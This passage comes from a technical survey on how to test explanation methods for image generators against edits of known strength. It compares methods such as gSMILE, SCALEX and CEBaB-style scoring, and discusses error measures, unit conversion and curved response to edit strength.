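| Img2Img-Turbo | Ten instructions | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Img2Img-Turbo | Ten pictures | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Diffusers-Inpaint | Ten instructions | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Diffusers-Inpaint | Ten pictures | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

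The accuracy figures look better than they are, because most words in an instruction are not keywords. If "snowing" is the only keyword in the seven-word instruction above, a heatmap that marks no words has an accuracy of 0.86. The AUROC doesn't have this problem, and for Instruct-Pix2Pix it is good.

A more serious problem is that the keywords are the words a person expects to matter. Diffusers-Inpaint scores below chance on AUROC, and the linear regression explains only 13% of the weighted variation in its results, compared with 72% for Instruct-Pix2Pix. Dehghani attributes the poor fit to the editor's poor performance. If so, the heatmaps may be right. If an editor ignores the word "snowing", a correct heatmap should give that word little weight, but this would count as a mistake in the keyword test. This is the blame problem again, and the thesis itself presents the scores as a measure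 of how well the editors perform.

A latent edit would avoid relying on expectations, but it doesn't change any words in the prompt. If someone generates a face from "a photo of a woman" and adds a smile with α = 2, every shortened prompt produces a picture with the same edit. Each word's correct share of the added smile is therefore zero, but gSMILE can attribute the smile only to words.

One adaptation of gSMILE would add the edit to the regression as an on–off variable alongside the words. The variable's weight should then rise with α. This would check whether gSMILE responds to the size of an edit, but the weight would still measure overall visual change, and gSMILE would not have to detect the edit on its own because the tester would have supplied it as a variable.

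A better adaptation would put the edit into the text encoding of a single word, such as "woman", as SAEdit does. The experimenter would then know which word carries the smile. The experimenter would also have to replace the DINOv2 distance with a smile score, which can go down as well as up. If the method finds that "woman" contributes 0.05 to the smile score before the edit and 0.35 after it, it attributes +0.30 to the edit. The subtraction is necessary because dropping "woman" removes the woman along with her smile. The result is in units of smile score, so the experimenter must convert it before comparing it with the edit scale.

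This would take a lot of computing. Dehghani and colleagues needed about 20 minutes to produce one explanation of Instruct-Pix2Pix using 60 shortened instructions. At that speed, explaining 100 faces at seven edit scales would take about 235 hours.

### Sentences about latent variables

Other researchers control the size of the edit and ask a model to describe the result. In *Explaining Latent Representations of Generative Models with Large Multimodal Models*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained nine variational autoencoders, which compress a picture into a few latent variables and rebuild it from them. They used three designs and three sets of pictures: handwritten digits, flat white shapes and coloured 3D objects. In each model, they moved one of six latent variables from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.6 and held the other five fixed. They then asked GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images,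 what was changing across the resulting row of 11 pictures.

GPT-4V's answers vary, so the researchers sampled several and used the average similarity between them as a certainty score. If the score fell below 0.74, the output was that there was no clear explanation. This cut-off agreed well with people's judgements of whether a row showed a clear pattern. It accepted no rows without a clear pattern and rejected about 6% of the rows that had one.

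Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *LatentExplainer*, extended the idea to diffusion models and to newer describing models, including GPT-4o. They set the autoencoders' latent variables to five values from −3 to 3 and edited each diffusion model at five strengths, from 0.1 to 0.5 for one and from 1 to 5 for Stable Diffusion. Their main addition was to tell the describing model what the rows of images had in common. For example, they might show it the same latent change from two starting points and tell it in the prompt that both rows showed the same pattern. On generated animal faces, GPT-4o scored 25.9 out of 100 for matching human descriptions with these prompts and 2.1 without them. A test with latent edits could similarly show the same smile edit on two faces.

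In both studies the experimenters knew exactly how far they had moved each variable, but they scored only the wording of the answers. They used automatic measures to compare the model's sentence with descriptions that people had written of the same rows. The sentence "the smile becomes wider" could therefore get full marks for both a sweep from −3 to 3 and a sweep from −1 to 1.

These measures are not even reliable for the sign of a change. One of them, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that two sentences share in the same order. In a made-up example, the human description is "the person's smile becomes wider". The answer "the person's smile becomes narrower" describes the opposite change but scores 0.8, because it shares four of the five words. "She grins more and more" is correct but scores 0, because it shares none.

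Some published scores have the same weakness. InstructBLIP, one of the models that Zhu, Liu and colleagues compared with GPT-4V, often repeated the question instead of giving an explanation. On one set of 3D shapes, it still scored 0.843 on BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, while GPT-4V scored 0.875.

The researchers learned more by reading the answers. GPT-4V tended to describe changes as changes of colour and often missed changes in scale, position and orientation. It once described a change in a wall's orientation as a change of background colour. When several attributes changed together, it typically named only one. Newer models have replaced all of those in the two studies and may well detect more changes, but a score for wording can't show whether they judge the size of a change correctly.

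The tester has to ask the model for an amount, and one possible procedure has two stages. The tester first shows the model an unlabelled pair of pictures and records its answer about what changed. The tester then shows the same face at α = 0 and α = 3, labelled 0 and 100, and asks where a third picture belongs on that scale. An answer of 67 converts to α = 2, and −67 to α = −2. The unlabelled pair has to come first because the labelled pictures reveal the attribute. They also make the size of the change easier to judge, so a good result would show only that the model can place a picture relative to two known ones.

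For a harder test, a tester could ask for a number from −10 to 10 without any labelled pictures, then convert it with a factor from the practice faces. If the model can only put pictures in order, it is better to score the order than to invent amounts.

The certainty score might also be useful, though not as a measure of edit size, because repeated descriptions of a small but obvious change, such as closed eyes, could agree perfectly. The score should be low at α = 0, and the smallest α at which it passes the cut-off would show how large an edit has to be before the model describes it consistently.

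### Alignment with a prompt

Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025), in *SCALEX*, use the generator's internal activations instead. They run Stable Diffusion on a prompt such as "a doctor" and record the activations at the U-Net's bottleneck, the h-space described earlier. Because these activations normally vary a lot from one denoising step to the next, the researchers add an adaptor that lets the model predict the finished picture in a single step. Recording the activations from that step gives one stable vector for each prompt.

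They then compare prompts by cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. For each profession they calculate

Δ = d(h_female, h_neutral) − d(h_male, h_neutral),

where d is the cosine distance and the three vectors come from prompts such as "a female doctor", "a doctor" and "a male doctor". A positive Δ means that the neutral prompt is closer to the male one. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Δ is 0.047 for "pilot" and almost exactly zero for "teacher".

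To check these numbers against actual pictures, Zeng and colleagues generated images from the neutral prompts and had CLIP classify the people in them by gender. It classified 58% of the teachers as women but only 2% of the pilots. Across the other professions, a higher Δ mostly goes with fewer women, with some large exceptions. "Doctor" has a higher Δ than "chef" (0.017 versus 0.014), but CLIP classified 45% of the doctors as women and only 12% of the chefs.

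This output is easier to compare with α because it is a signed number. A tester could replace "female" and "male" with "smiling" and "unsmiling", and replace the neutral vector with the activations recorded for an edited face. If the two distances were subtracted in the right order, the change in Δ from the unedited face to the edited one would be positive when the smile increased and negative when it decreased. Repeating this for age, hair length and other attributes would show which attribute changed most, as long as each had its own conversion factor.

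Each generator would also need its own factor. A Δ of about 0.04 corresponds to 2% women for "engineer" in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but to 10% women for "lawyer" in the larger Stable Diffusion XL.

Even within one generator, a single factor would fail for large edits because cosine distance depends only on the angle between vectors. In a constructed two-dimensional example, the unedited face is at (10, 0), the "smiling" prompt is at (10, 5), the "unsmiling" prompt is at (10, −5), and the edit moves the face to (10, α). The difference between the face's distances to the two prompts is 0.18 at α = 2 and 0.33 at α = 4, so doubling the edit nearly doubles the difference. Doubling the edit from α = 20 to α = 40 raises the difference only from 0.80 to 0.87. Measuring how far the activations moved along the line from "unsmiling" to "smiling" would avoid this flattening.

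If the experimenter makes the edit in h-space and the explanation also reads h-space, geometry alone determines the reported movement. Suppose the edit adds 2 units along a smile direction found from labelled faces, and that direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the one found from prompts. The reported movement must be 1.6 units, whatever the picture looks like. This is a useful check of whether the two directions agree, but it doesn't test an explanation of the image. It would be better to make the edit outside h-space, for instance with a Concept Slider, and then read h-space.

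Some evidence suggests that the prompt vectors affect the picture rather than merely correlate with it. When Zeng and colleagues added the vector for "a portrait of a woman" and subtracted the one for "a portrait of a man", a king, a farmer and a scientist all turned into women. They showed this in pictures but did not measure how the result depended on the size of the addition. The method also needs a U-Net, so it can't yet explain transformer models such as FLUX.

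### Slopes from gradual edits

Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, already make edits in graded steps, but to explain image classifiers. In one experiment, they used an editing model to gradually darken an animal's fur in a picture and recorded a cat-or-dog classifier's output at each step.

They controlled the edit with the guidance scale s. At each denoising step the editor estimates the noise twice, once with the instruction (e_text) and once without it (e_none), and uses

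e = e_none + s(e_text − e_none).

Raising s from 1 to 15 strengthened the instruction's effect, so s had the same role as α. The explanation is the average steepness of the classifier's response, ignoring sign. A value of 0.01 means the output changed by about one percentage point per step.

For the picture examined most closely, a classifier trained on ordinary data scored 0.0099 for fur colour. Two classifiers trained on data in which fur colour indicated the animal scored 0.0109 and 0.0110. Only these two changed their answer as the fur got darker, yet their scores were barely higher. The score did separate fur colour from background brightness, for which all three classifiers scored 0.0006 or less. It also worked well in a test on skin lesions, where a network trained on data in which coloured patches went with harmless moles scored 0.0053 for the patches, and the same network trained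 without the patches scored 0.0006.

Penzel and Denzler had good reason to ignore the sign, because steps in opposite directions can cancel out. As someone's hair goes from brown to grey to white, an age classifier might first raise its estimate and then lower it, since young people also bleach their hair. Suppose its scores for "old" are 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The signed steps average zero, which would suggest that hair colour has no effect, while their absolute sizes average 0.3. In a test against α, however, the sign matters, because a method that reported every smile edit in the wrong direction would have the same average steepness as an accurate one.

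For generators, the meaning of the slope depends on what replaces the classifier. If a smile classifier scores the edited faces, the slope describes the edit, which is useful for calibration but doesn't test an explanation. If the explanation method's reports are used instead, the slope measures how much the reported smile changes per unit of α. With the sign kept, a slope of +1 after conversion would mean that the reported change is correct on average, +0.5 that it is half the true change, and −1 that its direction is reversed.

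Penzel and Denzler's significance test also carries over. They shuffled the order of the classifier's outputs 10,000 times and checked whether the original score stood out. Reports that rise steadily stand out because their average step is unusually small. If a method reports −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the seven edit scales, the average step is 1, while random orders of the same numbers average about 2.7. The tester can try all 5,040 orders of seven reports, and only the rising and falling ones have an average step as small as 1. With five scales there are 120 orders, so the best possible p-value is 2/120, or about 0.017, which is above the 0.01 threshold they used. A tester with only five scales per face would therefore need to combine several faces.

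Averaging over steps assumes that the steps are equal in size. This was clearly true in one of Penzel and Denzler's experiments, where they photographed toy animals on a turntable and measured the rotation in degrees. Steps in guidance scale, like steps in α, may not be equal.

They also argue against editing internal activations, partly because one can't see what such an edit means. This is a fair point about classifiers, but a generator turns the edited code into a picture that anyone can inspect. Their other objection still applies to generators: an edit to a model's internals can't change a property the model never learned. A test based on latent edits can therefore only cover attributes that the generator can change.

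The table compares the four kinds of output before any of the conversions above.

| Method | Output | Signed? | Sized? | Conversion needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gSMILE, by Dehghani | A weight for each word | No, not for the attribute | Yes, as overall visual change | Put the edit in the text encoding, use a signed attribute score and subtract the unedited result |
| GPT-4V sweeps and LatentExplainer | A sentence | Only if the sentence says which way the attribute changed | No | Ask for a number, with or without labelled reference pictures |
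| SCALEX, by Zeng and colleagues | A difference between cosine distances | Yes | Yes, but it flattens for large edits | Subtract the unedited result, make the edit outside h-space and fit a factor for each generator and attribute |
| Property gradients, by Penzel and Denzler | An average slope | No | Yes, per step of the edit | Keep the sign and apply the slope to the explanation method's reports |

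## Measuring errors of size and direction

Once a tester has converted an explanation into signed amounts, they can measure its error in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which explanation method scores best. The next two subsections use invented examples that assume the true change equals α.

### One attribute

Suppose six imaginary methods each report on one face at seven smile edits, from α = −3 to α = 3.

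| What the method reports | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Signs correct | Pearson | Spearman | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true change | 0.86 | 1.00 | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The true change plus 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 of 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only −2, 0 or 2, with the right sign | 0.57 | 0.57 | 6 of 6 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| The true change, except 0 at α = 3 | 0.43 | 1.29 | 5 of 6 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
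| The reverse of the true change | 3.43 | 16.00 | 0 of 6 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Always 0 | 1.71 | 4.00 | 0 of 6 | Undefined | Undefined | 0.00 |

The mean absolute error is the average gap between the reported and the true change. The mean squared error squares each gap before averaging, so a few large mistakes can outweigh many small ones. The method that misses the largest edit has the lowest absolute error in the table, but three other methods have a lower squared error.

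Sign accuracy is the share of edits for which the method reports the right sign, regardless of size. It leaves out α = 0, where the right answer has no sign, so the tester must count false alarms on unedited pictures separately. The second method would produce such false alarms, since it reports a smile of 1 when nothing has changed.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the reports, plotted against the true changes, follow a straight line. Any rising line gets a 1, even if it is too shallow or too high. Spearman correlation compares only rank order, so any method that puts the edits in the right order gets a 1. A method that reported α³/9 for a true change of α would have a Spearman correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of 0.93.

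Correlations also depend on which scales the tester chose. If a method's reports equal α plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the expected Pearson correlation is about 0.63 for scales from −1 to 1 and 0.89 for scales from −3 to 3, even though the method is equally accurate in both tests.

The slope from a regression of reported change on true change can be used to detect a method that halves every change, but not one that adds 1 to every change. The slope can also be 1 even when a method makes large errors, if those errors cancel out. For example, if a method triples the true change on half the faces and reverses its sign on the other half, the slope is exactly 1, though the Pearson correlation is only 0.45.

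All these measures compare reports with the true change. The fit of a surrogate model, such as the regression in gSMILE, measures only how well the model reproduces the data it was fitted to. That fit could be excellent even if the data had nothing to do with smiling.

### Several attributes

Scoring one attribute at a time can't show that a method has named the wrong one. For that, the tester writes the changes as a list, here (smile, age, glasses). The true change t is (2, 0, 0), and r is the reported change. Three distances are useful:

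- The L2 distance, ‖r − t‖, is the straight-line distance between the two lists: square the differences, add them up and take the square root.
- The cosine distance, 1 − (r · t)/(‖r‖‖t‖), is the same measure of angle that Zeng and colleagues used. It rises to 2 if the lists point in opposite directions.
- The norm difference, |‖r‖ − ‖t‖|, compares only their lengths.

| Report | L2 distance | Cosine distance | Norm difference | Mean absolute error |
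|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| B: (1.2, 1.6, 0) | 1.79 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.80 |
| C: (−2, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| All zeros | 2 | Undefined | 2 | 0.67 |

Report A gives the right attribute and sign but half the correct size. Report B gives the right total size but assigns most of the change to age. Report C gives the right attribute and size but the wrong sign.

A scores best on L2 and cosine distance. B and C tie for best on norm difference, even though C points backwards. The all-zeros report scores better than C on L2. It also scores better than B on mean absolute error but worse on L2, because B's error is spread over two attributes and squaring penalises one large error more than the same total error spread out.

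The three distances are related by a simple formula:

L2² = (norm difference)² + 2‖r‖‖t‖ × (cosine distance).

For B, this gives 0 + 2 × 2 × 2 × 0.4 = 3.2, whose square root is 1.79. The first term is the error of size and the second is the error of direction. The second term shrinks as the report gets shorter, so a method that cannot identify what changed can improve its L2 score by reporting a very small change.

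The cosine distance is undefined for an empty report. If the tester drops those cases, a method can improve its score by returning empty reports for difficult faces. One solution is to assign an empty report a distance of 1, the same as for a report at right angles to the truth, and to publish the number of empty reports.

The mean absolute error depends on how many attributes are on the list. Report A's error is 0.33 with three attributes but would be 0.10 with ten, because the report would correctly give zero for the seven extra attributes. Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026), in *MotionBench-XAI*, found the same problem in a benchmark for explanations of models that classify movement, heart recordings and sound. Those explanations divide the credit for a prediction among parts of the input, such as body joints or stretches of time. Papillon et al. caution that the mean absolute error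 can be compared only between explanations that divide the input in the same way.

They pair it with one minus the Pearson correlation, which doesn't depend on the units of the report. But across a list of attributes, this measure can miss false alarms. The report (3, 1, 1) has a perfect Pearson correlation with (2, 0, 0), because adding 1 to every attribute doesn't affect the correlation. Its cosine distance is 0.10, which at least reflects the invented changes in age and glasses.

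### CEBaB: edited reviews as ground truth

A search of arXiv for "synthetic validation" with latent edit scales and for "slider strength" found no study that ran the complete test on an explanation method for an image generator. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses edited photographs to test explanations of vision-language models, which take in pictures and text but produce only text. One of its edits replaces seagulls with pigeons, a change that doesn't vary by degree.

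The best template for the scoring comes from research on language. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them so that only one aspect changed. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, each of which could be positive, negative or unmentioned. In their example, a review praises the lobster and decor but complains about a rude waiter. To make the food negative, an editor calls the lobster terrible instead of excellent and leaves the rest alone.

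The result was 15,089 texts. Five people labelled the aspects of each text, and five people gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the aspect matched what the editor intended. Latent edits also need this sort of check on the ground truth.

The models to be explained read a review's text and predict its star rating as a list of five probabilities, one for each number of stars. For each rewritten review, the true answer is the individual causal concept effect, which is the model's output on the edited review minus its output on the original. In a constructed example, the original gets (0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.50, 0.30) and the version with bad food gets (0.20, 0.50, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05). The effect is (0.15, 0.45, 0.10, −0.45, −0.25), a shift from four and five stars towards two. An explanation method has to predict this effect without seeing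 the edited review.

This ground truth describes the model, not the restaurant, so it avoids the blame problem. Changing the service from negative to positive raises the human rating of a review by 0.98 stars on average, but it raises the prediction of BERT, one of the explained language models, by 1.42 stars. An explanation that put the effect on BERT's prediction at 0.98 stars would be wrong, even though it matched the human ratings.

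Abraham and colleagues scored each method by the average L2 distance, cosine distance and norm difference between its estimates and the true effects. These are the results for BERT with five-star ratings, where lower scores are better.

| Method | How it estimates the effect | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | Uses the model's output on another real review with the wanted aspect labels | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
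| S-Learner | Predicts the model's output from the aspect labels with a simple regression | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| CONEXP | Compares average outputs for reviews with the old and new label | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| INLP | Erases the aspect from the model's activations | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | Trains a second model that lacks the aspect | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | Measures sensitivity to a direction in the activations that stands for the aspect | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
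| ConceptSHAP | Divides the credit for the output among the aspects | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random | Subtracts one random list of probabilities from another | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

S-Learner does best on L2 distance, INLP on cosine distance and Approx on norm difference. INLP's lead over Approx is within the variation between training runs, so Abraham and colleagues treat the two as tied. Their main conclusion is that most published methods fail to beat Approx, which they included only as a simple baseline.

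TCAV has the same L2 score as CONEXP even though its cosine distance is no better than chance, probably because its reported effects were tiny. By the formula above, the L2 distance and the norm difference are equal only if a report is zero or points in exactly the right direction. TCAV's two values are nearly equal, at 0.82 and 0.78, and its direction is clearly wrong. If its effects were indeed tiny, a report of all zeros would have an L2 score of about 0.8 on this task, and only S-Learner is clearly better than that. The table of results has a random baseline but no all-zeros baseline, and a test of image explanations should include both.

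The comparison isn't entirely fair to TCAV. Approx, S-Learner and CONEXP receive both the aspect and its new label, while TCAV receives only the aspect. It gives the same answer for a given review whatever the new label is, so it has little chance of getting the direction right. An image test would be unfair in the same way if some methods received the information that the smile had increased and others had to infer it from the pictures.

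The ground truth in CEBaB has some noise because two people can make the same change differently. The dataset includes 176 pairs of edits in which both edits change the same review with the same goal, and most pairs have ratings within one star of each other. A latent edit with a fixed seed doesn't vary this way, but there is comparable uncertainty in the direction d, since another set of labelled faces would give a slightly different smile direction.

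### Letting a language model write the edits

Human editing is slow, and at 25 cents an edit, the new reviews in CEBaB cost about $3,200 before anyone checked them. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rewrite the reviews instead. Their explanation was the difference between the model's outputs on the original review and on ChatGPT's version. They scored this against the difference between its outputs on the original and on the human edit.

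Averaged over five explained models and all three distances, the error was 0.30 when the prompt included a few example edits and 0.32 when it didn't. A small model trained on the human edits did slightly better, at 0.28. Approx's error was much higher, at 0.58.

Running a large language model for every explanation is slow, so Gat and colleagues also developed a matching method that is up to 1,000 times faster. It searches a collection of existing reviews for one that resembles the edited version. Its error was 0.52, the lowest of the matching methods, and fell to 0.46 when it averaged over the ten best matches. Averaging over several estimates improved every method they tried, and might also help an image explainer whose answers vary from run to run.

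Averaging the three distances into one number can hide differences between them. One matching method used a network trained to predict star ratings, and its overall error was 0.66, the same as for matching reviews at random. But when the explained model was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the method did better than random matching on L2 distance (0.72 against 0.88) and worse on cosine distance, which measures only direction (0.78 against 0.64).

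Gat and colleagues then had a language model write the ground truth too. GPT-4 rewrote tweets on subjects such as feminism and climate change as if the author had a different age, gender or job. ChatGPT's edits again gave the best explanations, with an error of 0.39 against 0.59 for their matching method. But they point out that a language model wrote both the answers and the winning explanations. GPT-4 and ChatGPT may share tendencies, such as the way they imitate a teenager, which would lower the measured error without making the explanation any better.

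*LIBERTy*, a benchmark by Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), uses explicit formulas for how the facts in a text depend on each other, such as how a job applicant's education depends on other characteristics. GPT-4o turned each set of facts into a text, using a fixed writing template and a fixed description of the author. To make an edit, the researchers changed one fact, recalculated whatever depended on it and had GPT-4o write the text again with everything else held constant. This is close to changing the edit strength α in an image generator while keeping the seed.

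The ranking reversed on this benchmark. Edits by language models had an average error of 0.55, while the best of the matching methods had 0.34. That method searched for matches with a network trained to predict the final label. A similar method had done no better than random matching on the restaurant reviews.

Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because its ground truth was human edits of short texts, which the models are good at imitating. That skill was much less useful when the ground truth came from a set of formulas. An image test could easily favor some methods in the same way. If the experimenter finds the smile direction with CLIP, a method that also relies on CLIP has an advantage that it might not have if the direction came from human labels.

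### Units and what a conversion hides

In the worked example, the reported and true values are both in units of α. Suppose instead that a method reports the change in CLIP's similarity score between the picture and the word "smiling". For an edit with α = 2, the score rises from 0.21 to 0.25. Subtracting 0.04 from 2 gives an error of 1.96. If the method multiplied its scores by 100, the error would be 2, and if it multiplied them by 50, the error would be 0. These errors depend on the scale of the scores, so they don't measure how accurate the explanation is.

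The conversion factor from practice faces, described earlier, solves this problem, but when the reports are noisy, the tester can fit it in more than one way. One is to find the factor that best predicts α from the reports. Another is to measure how steeply the reports rise with α and divide the reports by that slope. If the correlation on the practice faces is 0.8, the converted reports have a slope of 0.64 against α under the first procedure and 1 under the second. The first gives smaller squared errors but understates large edits. The tester should state which procedure they used, because a slope of 0.64 on the test faces could come from the fit rather than the explanation method.

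Any conversion also hides overall exaggeration or understatement, so a method that always reports half the true change gets a perfect score. That is fair for CLIP scores, which have no natural unit, but not for a method meant to report age in years.

Using a separate factor for each attribute hides more than using a single factor for all of them. If a method reports 0.02 per unit of smile and 0.20 per unit of age, age changes look ten times as important, and separate factors would erase this difference. A single factor would preserve it, but only makes sense if an edit of strength α = 1 is an equally big change for smile and age, which it usually isn't. *FreeSliders* (2025), which proposes sliders that need no training, notes that different concepts work at different ranges of scale.

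A method from face recognition research can make the units of α more comparable. *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets* (2021) finds latent codes for real photographs, then sets the edit scale for each attribute to the average distance between the faces that have it and the attribute's boundary. One unit of smile and one unit of age would then each equal the typical distance of real faces from the corresponding boundary, although viewers might still find one change more striking.

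A conversion can even count damage to the image as a bigger smile. *FreeSliders* warns that degraded images sometimes get high scores for matching a concept, so it also measures how similar each edited picture is to the original. A tester who uses concept-matching scores should do the same.

Multiplying by a constant doesn't make an uneven scale even, as *UniSlider* (2026) notes of sliders whose designers just rescale the strength to run from 0 to 1. *Kontinuous Kontext* (2025) reports that directly scaling some of its editor's internal settings changed the picture in ways that didn't track the strength of the edit, and it trains a separate network to convert edit strength into settings.

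If no conversion seems trustworthy, the tester can score just the order of the effects. Gat and colleagues call an explanation method order-faithful if it ranks one change above another exactly when the true effect is larger. Toker and colleagues turned this into a score by measuring the share of comparisons that a method orders correctly. Their best method scored 0.74, and the language model's edits scored 0.49, about what would be expected from guessing.

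For smile edits, the seven scales give 21 pairs to compare on each face, and these pairs need no unit conversion. Comparing a smile edit with an age edit requires a common unit, because the tester has to know which edit was larger.

### Averages and intervals

A tester can average the reports before measuring the error, or measure the error of each report before averaging. Suppose a method reports a change of 4 for half the faces and 0 for the other half, when the true change is 2 for every face. The average report is 2, which is correct, even though each report is off by 2. Abraham and colleagues define both kinds of score but use the individual one, because they think the most practical question is why a model gave a particular output for a particular text. The average is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a method exaggerates smiles in general.

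The tester also has to decide how much weight to give each kind of edit. CEBaB has 1,316 pairs of reviews that differ in whether the food is negative or unmentioned but only 208 such pairs for noise, so an average over all pairs would mostly reflect food. Gat and colleagues average within each of the 24 kinds of change before averaging across them. A test on images could likewise average within each combination of attribute and edit scale before combining the results. Publishing the separate averages as well would show whether a method fails only on small edits or only on edits to age.

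An interval around the average should show how much the score might change with a different set of faces. Abraham and colleagues instead give the variation between five training runs of the explained model, and Papillon and colleagues give the variation between different classifiers or different divisions of the data. Both are useful, but neither shows how much the score depends on which reviews or recordings were in the test.

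The bootstrap is a standard way to get such an interval. The tester draws 100 faces at random from the 100 test faces, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Each draw should keep all the edits of a face together, because a method that is wrong about one picture of a face will often be wrong about the others. In a made-up example, 100 faces have six edits each, the average error is 0.60, and its standard deviation between faces is 0.50. If the six errors for each face are nearly identical, the interval should be about 0.50 to 0.70. Treating the 600 edits as independent would give a far too narrow interval of 0.56 to 0.64.

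To compare two methods, the tester should use the same faces for both and compute the interval for the difference in their errors. Some faces are harder than others for every method, and taking the difference removes much of that variation. An interval over faces doesn't cover uncertainty about the smile direction, so the tester should repeat the whole procedure with directions fitted to several sets of labelled faces.

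Some of the measured error may also come from the test itself. Papillon and colleagues created artificial data for which they could calculate the right answer, then ran a reference version of their explanation procedure that used the exact data distribution. On one dataset, the reference version still had an error of 0.21 on their correlation measure, mainly because it used few random samples. A learned method got 0.12 on the same data, so lower error is possible, but an error of 0.2 doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is bad.

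For images, a tester could convert a smile classifier's measured changes in the same way and score them as if they were an explanation. If these measurements differ from α by 0.5 units on average, an explanation method that is off by 0.6 does about as well as the classifier.

The data of Papillon and colleagues have two exact answers, depending on how one fills in the hidden parts of the input. The same explanations from one method had an error of 0.00 against the first answer and 0.25 against the second. The choice between α and viewers' judgements as the truth could matter just as much.

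## When edit strength and visible change are not proportional

An explanation method can describe every edited picture correctly and still get a bad score when the attribute does not change in proportion to the edit scale.

### A perfect explanation with a large error

In a constructed example, an edit of strength α produces a picture whose amount of smile is tanh(α), which is close to α near zero but levels off below 1 as α grows. The explanation method measures the smile in every picture perfectly, so it also reports tanh(α).

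| α | Smile in the picture, and reported | Error against α | Report after rescaling | Error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 1.01 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 2.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.17 | 0.83 |
| Mean | | 0.83 | | 0.52 |

The rescaling multiplies every report by 2.18, the factor that gives the smallest squared error. It reduces the error for the two largest edits but increases it for the two smallest, because no single factor can turn a curve into a straight line. The Spearman correlation is 1 because the reports are in the right order, and the Pearson correlation is 0.90.

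The test can even favour a worse method. A method that reported twice the actual smile would have a mean absolute error of 0.51 against α, while the perfect method would have an error of 0.83.

The error of 0.83 comes from the ground truth, because the explanation describes the picture, and the strength of the smile in the picture is tanh(α).

### Why response curves bend

The training data have a lot to do with the shape of the curve. Plumerault, Le Borgne and Hudelot (2020), in *Controlling Generative Models with Continuous Factors of Variations*, write an attribute t, such as an object's position, as

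t = g(s),

where s is the code's position along a unit-length direction and g is a curve that always rises. An edit moves the code from s to s + α, so the attribute changes by g(s + α) − g(s).

Random codes follow a standard normal distribution, so most have an s near 0 and few have one beyond 2 or −2. A short step along the direction passes over some share of all the codes, and it must pass over the same share of all the images they produce. Rearranging the formula that Plumerault and colleagues give for this relation yields

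slope of g at s = (density of codes at s) ÷ (density of images with the attribute value g(s)).

The attribute therefore changes quickly where codes are common but images with that value are rare, and slowly in the opposite case.

Their worked example is dSprites, a set of small pictures of white shapes on a black background, with every horizontal position equally common. If positions run from −0.5 to 0.5, the curve is g(s) = ½ erf(s/√2), where erf is a standard S-shaped function. Moving from s = 0 to s = 1 shifts the shape by 34% of its range, the next unit shifts it by 14%, and the one after that by only 2%. This saturation doesn't mean that anything is wrong with the generator.

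To check the prediction, Plumerault and colleagues trained four variational autoencoders on dSprites and measured each shape's position as the centre of its white pixels. The measured curves had the predicted S-shape. This is good evidence because the positions were calculated directly from the pixels.

The same formula accounts for abrupt switches. Suppose 89.5% of generated faces have no glasses, 9.5% have complete glasses and 1% have something in between, such as faint frames. A face that starts at s = 0 has no glasses until s reaches 1.25, and by 1.31 the glasses are complete. An edit of α = 1 or any negative α therefore has no visible effect, α = 1.5 adds the glasses, and α = 3 adds nothing more. An explanation that reports the same glasses at α = 2 and α = 3 is right, even though the second edit is 50% stronger.

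The slope differs between positive and negative edits when an image starts away from the middle of its range. In the dSprites example, a shape that starts at s = 1 moves by 14% of its range for α = 1 but by 34% for α = −1.

For normally distributed codes, the formula gives a straight line only if the attribute is also normally distributed. A claim like Kwon and colleagues', that attributes change linearly in h-space, may therefore hold for only some attributes. The formula also assumes that the attribute depends on a single direction and always rises along it, and it can't predict what happens far outside the range of ordinary codes, where images break down.

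Diffusion models can also respond unevenly to equal increases in edit strength. *MidSteer* (2026) includes results for an existing steering method, CASteer, at strengths from 1 to 5. When CASteer steers images of violence towards peace, the score for violence starts at 61.8 and falls to 60.5, 58.5, 55.7, 52.8 and 51.4. The third and fourth steps each lower the score by almost 3 points, about twice as much as the first or last.

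Sometimes an edit causes no visible change at any strength. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, the generator drew hands with five fingers even when the prompt asked for six, so steering between prompts for five and six fingers could not add a finger. An explanation method that reported no change would be correct at every edit strength.

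### How far BigGAN could be pushed

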